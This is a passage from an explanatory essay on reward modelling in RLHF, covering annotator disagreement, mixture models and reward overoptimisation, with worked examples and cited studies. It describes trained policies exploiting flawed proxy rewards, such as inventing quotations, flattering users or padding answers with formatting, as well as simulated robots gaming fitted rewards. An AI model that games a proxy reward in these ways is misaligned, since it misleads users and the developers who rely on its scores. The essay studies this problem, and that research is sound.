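Inattention probably doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

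Even consistent annotators may read the same guidelines differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups. Personalising the system may be appropriate if people disagree because of their values, but if they disagree about what the question means, the developer should rewrite it.

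Small changes to a question can also change what a reward measures. Coyne contrasts asking whether most people would find an output offensive with asking whether the system should be unable to produce it. Someone could consistently say that most people would find a rude joke offensive and that the system should still be able to produce it. A developer might call the reward "harmlessness" in either case, although the first set of answers describes public opinion and the second describes a policy.

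### Biases and errors in a mixture

Fitting a mixture doesn't remove an error that every type of annotator makes. Suppose one type likes a formal tone and another a friendly one, but both check the facts only 40% of the time. Both fitted rewards will then include the weight of 1.26 on length, and for answers in the same tone, both will rank the long wrong answer above the short correct one. Averaging the types, protecting the worst-off type and minimising regret all produce this same wrong ranking. Pareto optimality even requires it, because both types appear to prefer the long answer.

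If only some people make the error, they look like a group with different values. Say that everybody wants correct answers, but half of the annotators always check and the other half never do. With enough linked answers from each person, a mixture will find two types:

| Fitted type | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who always check | 2.20 | 0 |
| Annotators who never check | 0 | 2.20 |

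These types would pass most of the earlier tests for real groups, since the annotators do fall into two groups. But the groups differ in effort, and a developer who mistakes this for a difference in taste might train a separate chatbot for the second group, one that gives long answers whether or not they are correct.

A single reward would weight both features at 1.10, which hides the problem without solving it. The mixture at least separates the careful annotators from the others, so a developer with a few verified answers could see which type to trust. This is safe only when answers can be checked against a standard. On a question of values, the same procedure could lead the developer to dismiss a minority as careless for disagreeing.

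Showing both groups the verified answers would help establish whether the second group really prefers length. Tone and politics have no verified answers, so the developer could instead give people more time, or the best arguments on each side, and see who changes their mind. Somebody would then have to judge whether those people had corrected a mistake or just given in to a persuasive argument.

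## Can a reward that predicts comparisons well still produce a bad policy?

Training a language model on a fitted reward can make the model worse even if annotators make no systematic mistakes and the reward predicts their choices almost perfectly. The developer measures the reward model's error on responses in the dataset, but training raises the probability of the highest-scoring responses, which annotators may rarely have compared.

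### One rare, overrated response

Suppose a language model answers a question in one of three ways. About half of its answers are clear, about half are vague, and one in a thousand contains an invented quotation. The true reward is 1 for a clear answer, 0 for a vague one and −2 for one with an invented quotation. The reward model scores clear and vague answers correctly but gives answers with invented quotations a reward of 3.

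If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently, about 0.2% of comparisons involve an invented quotation. The predicted probabilities are off by 83 percentage points on those pairs and exact on all the others, so the average error is 0.17 points, which would hardly show up in a test on held-out comparisons.

Such errors happen easily. If annotators compare an invented quotation with a vague answer only once, the quotation has a 12% chance of winning. A dataset with thousands of prompts can contain many of these chance wins.

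A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer would invent a quotation every time. RLHF normally prevents such a large change by subtracting β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the reference model and r the fitted reward. The table shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker.

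| β | Answers with an invented quotation | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 2.19 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 2.96 | −1.93 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces vague answers with clear ones. With further training, the true reward falls while the fitted reward keeps rising, so a developer who sees only the fitted reward would choose the policy in the last row.

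### How rare is too rare?

Let ε be the reward model's average error over the responses in the data. If a kind of response makes up a share p of the data, the model can overrate it by as much as ε/p. In the example, ε is 0.005 and p is 0.001, so the error can be as large as 5.

To make a low average error sufficient, the data would have to include every bad response often enough. That is possible with three kinds of answer but not with free text. If there are a million different bad answers to a prompt, at least one of them makes up no more than a millionth of the data, and an average error of 0.000005 would still allow the model to overrate it by 5. (This assumes that the model can misjudge one answer without misjudging similar ones. Shared weights make that less likely, but they can also spread a mistake to a whole class of answers.)

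The penalty changes this, at least in principle. If the fitted rewards span a range of R, the best penalised policy never produces a response more than e^(R/β) times as often as the reference model does. So if the data come from the reference model, the average error on the policy's own responses is at most

e^(R/β) × ε.

In the example, R is 3. With β = 1, the factor is 20 and the error is at most 0.1. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 3.3 million and the bound is useless. With a penalty, a sufficiently accurate reward model therefore guarantees a good result, but the accuracy required grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The guarantee is also relative to the best policy under the same penalty, which may not be very good if the reference model is poor. It doesn't cover a dataset like *HelpSteer3-Preference*, whose responses come from other models, because a response the reference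 model often gives may be rare in the data.

### Maximum likelihood and pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove both that maximum likelihood converges and that the policy based on it can fail. They assume a single true reward, a weighted sum of d known features, and Bradley–Terry choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small regularising term,

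average squared error in the reward gaps ≤ C (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n),

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. γ gets exponentially smaller as the largest possible reward grows, because near-certain choices reveal little about the size of a gap. The average runs over the pairs in the dataset, so a direction that annotators rarely compared hardly counts.

The counterexample has four responses. We can call the two features that matter flattery, which lowers the true reward by 1, and a summary, which raises it by 0.1. All but one of the n comparisons are between the two flattering responses. The remaining one is between the flattering response without a summary and the response with neither feature. The flattering response wins that comparison 27% of the time, and when it does, the fit gives flattery the largest weight the estimator's cap allows, about 1.36.

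| Response | True reward | Fitted reward after the unlucky comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering, with summary | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| Flattering, no summary | −1 | 1.36 |
| Plain, with summary | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plain, no summary | 0 | 0 |

The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, then loses at least 1. Adding comparisons between the two flattering responses doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons there are, working through the proof for more than 500. Yet with 1,000 comparisons, the average squared error in the reward gaps is only about 0.006, because the large error affects a single pair.

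Their remedy is pessimism. The developer scores each policy by the lowest value it gets from any weights consistent with the data. One comparison can't show whether flattery is good or bad, so the pessimistic policy avoids it. The effect of a summary is well measured, and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

However, pessimism needs a baseline, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. In this example, pessimism works if the baseline is the plain response. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as a rule of thumb, but here those belong to the flattering response without a summary. With that baseline, the plain responses are the uncertain ones, and the pessimistic policy would choose flattering responses. Pessimism protects against poorly tested changes from the baseline, so it leads to a good policy only if the data cover the difference between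 the baseline and a good response.

For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximating pessimism by penalising deviation from the original policy, as InstructGPT's developers did. More recently, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the learned reward as uncertain and applies robust optimisation.

The convergence result is also weaker for neural networks, since Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that a network's predicted choice probabilities converge if the true reward is smooth and training gets close to the best fit. But this guarantee, too, covers only the average error over comparisons like those in the dataset.

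### When the model can't be right everywhere

In Zhu and colleagues' example, comparing plain and flattering responses more often would solve the problem. More comparisons aren't enough if no setting of the reward model matches people's real preferences. The setting that best fits comparisons of the original model's responses may then fit the trained model's responses badly.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is generally the best available only for the first policy update. Standard RLHF may therefore not reach the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons and training. They credit several earlier papers, including one by Fluri and colleagues, with linking this problem to a shift in the distribution of responses.

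Their correction refits the reward model to the same comparisons but gives more weight to responses that the current policy produces more often. In the β = 0.3 row of the first table, a comparison between an invented quotation and a clear answer would count about 460 times as much as before. This could correct the reward with enough such comparisons, but a single win by chance would be weighted just as heavily. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that weighting increases the variance and that the corrected method needn't reach the best policy either. They report that it clearly outperformed standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

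An older experiment shows how badly a fitted reward can fail outside its training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot movements, labelled using a known true reward. They then trained one set of robots on the fitted reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
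|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the fitted reward depended on the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two distances rank spoon positions the same way while the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most of the training data. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed distance keeps falling, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

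Poor training doesn't explain the failures, because in all three tasks the fitted reward gave the robots trained on it a higher score than the successful robots. Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input helped a lot in the reaching task. Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out comparisons was not strongly related to how well the robots did, and that robots trained on some rewards with over 99% accuracy still failed.

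### From GPT-3 to current models

The standard measurements for language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used GPT-3 models and replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They then fitted smaller proxy models to 100,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

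They describe the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning the curve is

d (a − b log d),

and for best-of-n sampling, where the proxy picks the best of n responses, it is d (a − b d), with different constants a and b. Best-of-n therefore does best at d = a/(2b), and reinforcement learning at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

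More comparisons and larger proxy reward models gave better results. Penalizing distance from the starting policy had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, and didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance. This result about the penalty may depend on the training settings used.

The fall in gold reward also rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, choosing responses with high proxy scores would still raise the gold reward, only by less than expected. If the noise and the gold reward had equal variances, the gold reward would rise by half as much as the proxy score. For the gold reward to fall, the errors must be concentrated among high-scoring responses in some other way, as they are with the invented quotations.

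DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO-type methods when GPT-4 judges the responses, and that correcting for length didn't eliminate the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

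Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured the gap in a more recent model, Qwen3-1.7B. They fitted a proxy to 3,000 comparisons and used two stronger reward models as the gold standard. After about 650 training steps, the proxy scored the policies' responses 0.68 to 0.71 standard deviations higher than the gold standard did. The responses averaged 16.5 headers and bold phrases and 15.5 list markers, features that reward models often score highly even when quality doesn't improve. The gap therefore persists in a current small model, but the study doesn't show how large it is in the biggest commercial systems, and its gold standard again consists of models rather than people.

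The same experiments test whether a developer can predict the effect of repairing a reward model. Wang and colleagues sample responses from the current policy, score them with the old and new reward models, and calculate how the change in score varies with the gap between proxy and gold reward. This calculation ranked the repairs almost perfectly by their effect over the first 30 training steps (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the ranking of their artificial edits had reversed, although real upgrades kept their order. So even a check on the policy's own responses can become unreliable as training continues.

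Their runs used β = 0.005 with standardised rewards. Taken literally, the formula for the best penalised policy would multiply the odds of a response by e^200 for each standard deviation of extra reward. Real training doesn't go that far. When they varied β, the change in the policy levelled off at about half of what the formula implies. This suggests that the limits of training provide some protection that the stated penalty doesn't.

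### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to pick out good ones, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. They therefore propose ordinary classifiers as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model and compare the two in over 12,000 experimental runs.

The argument holds for best-of-n sampling, where the policy picks the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt, so the sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter. A correct order also gives some protection in RLHF with a penalty, where the best policy raises the probability of higher-scoring responses relative to lower-scoring ones. If the order is right for every response to a prompt, the policy's average true reward on that prompt can't be lower than the reference model's.

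But the policy can still put its effort in the wrong place. Suppose that the better of two answers is worth 3 more on a medical question and 0.3 more on a question of style, and that the reference model gives each answer half the time. A reward model that swaps the two gaps still ranks every pair correctly. With β = 1, the results are:

| Reward | Better medical answer | Better style answer | Average true gain over the worse answers |
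|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 50% | 50% | 0.83 |
| True gaps | 95% | 57% | 1.52 |
| Swapped gaps | 57% | 95% | 1.00 |

Small gaps in reward can also make training less effective. Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that language models learn better from rewards that vary more between responses. The size of the gaps also matters when an action has uncertain outcomes, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that could guess or ask for clarification.

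More importantly, a reward model can order most pairs correctly and still misrank some responses. The reward model in the first example orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, but the few it gets wrong involve the response it ranks first. Correct ordering is enough only if it also holds for the responses the trained policy will produce.

Sun and colleagues also assume that every response has one true utility, from which annotators deviate randomly. With mixed preferences there may be no single correct order, and knowing how each type orders the responses isn't enough to tell which one has the highest average reward, as in the Pell Grant example.

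### Small types and unfamiliar responses

Fitting a separate reward to each type of annotator removes that conflict but divides the data. Suppose 5% of annotators prefer answers in very simple language, while the rest prefer technical ones. Of 10,000 comparisons, 100 pair a simple answer with an ordinary one, and 5,000 pair a technical answer with an ordinary one. If annotators see pairs at random, those who prefer simple language judge simple answers about 5 times, while those who prefer technical answers judge technical ones about 4,750 times.

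If each type really gives its favourite style a lead of 1, the standard error of the estimated lead is about 1.0 for the small type and 0.03 for the large one, even if the developer knows everybody's type. Having to infer the types would make the estimates worse. The small type's five choices barely affect the overall likelihood.

A policy designed for the small type will depend heavily on the few comparisons that include simple answers, because it should move towards those answers and the reference model rarely gives them. If this type actually dislikes some variant of simple language, giving it a lead of −0.5, that variant would still win at least three of five comparisons 28% of the time. Training could then make the chatbot use a style that this type dislikes. Max–min and regret have the same problem, because they don't weight types by size.

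Pessimism would prevent this mistake, but it would wrongly leave the small type with ordinary answers. Subtracting two standard errors from the true lead of 1 leaves 0.93 for the large type and about −1 for the small one, so only the large type would get its favourite style.

Errors grow when data are scarce, so I infer that small types suffer most from over-optimisation. Zhu and colleagues' theorems don't show this directly because they assume one true reward and no types. Neither does Chakraborty and colleagues' result for outnumbered groups, which comes from a single reward fitted to everyone. One could test the inference by simulating types with known rewards, training a policy on each type's fitted reward, and checking whether the true reward peaks earlier for the smaller types.

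Choosing comparisons deliberately should help. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about pairs whose differences the existing data cover poorly, and Tien and colleagues recommend collecting feedback interactively. If members of the small type judged 500 pairs that include a simple answer, the standard error would fall from about 1.0 to 0.1. But the developer would first have to know who those people are and which unfamiliar answers they might like.
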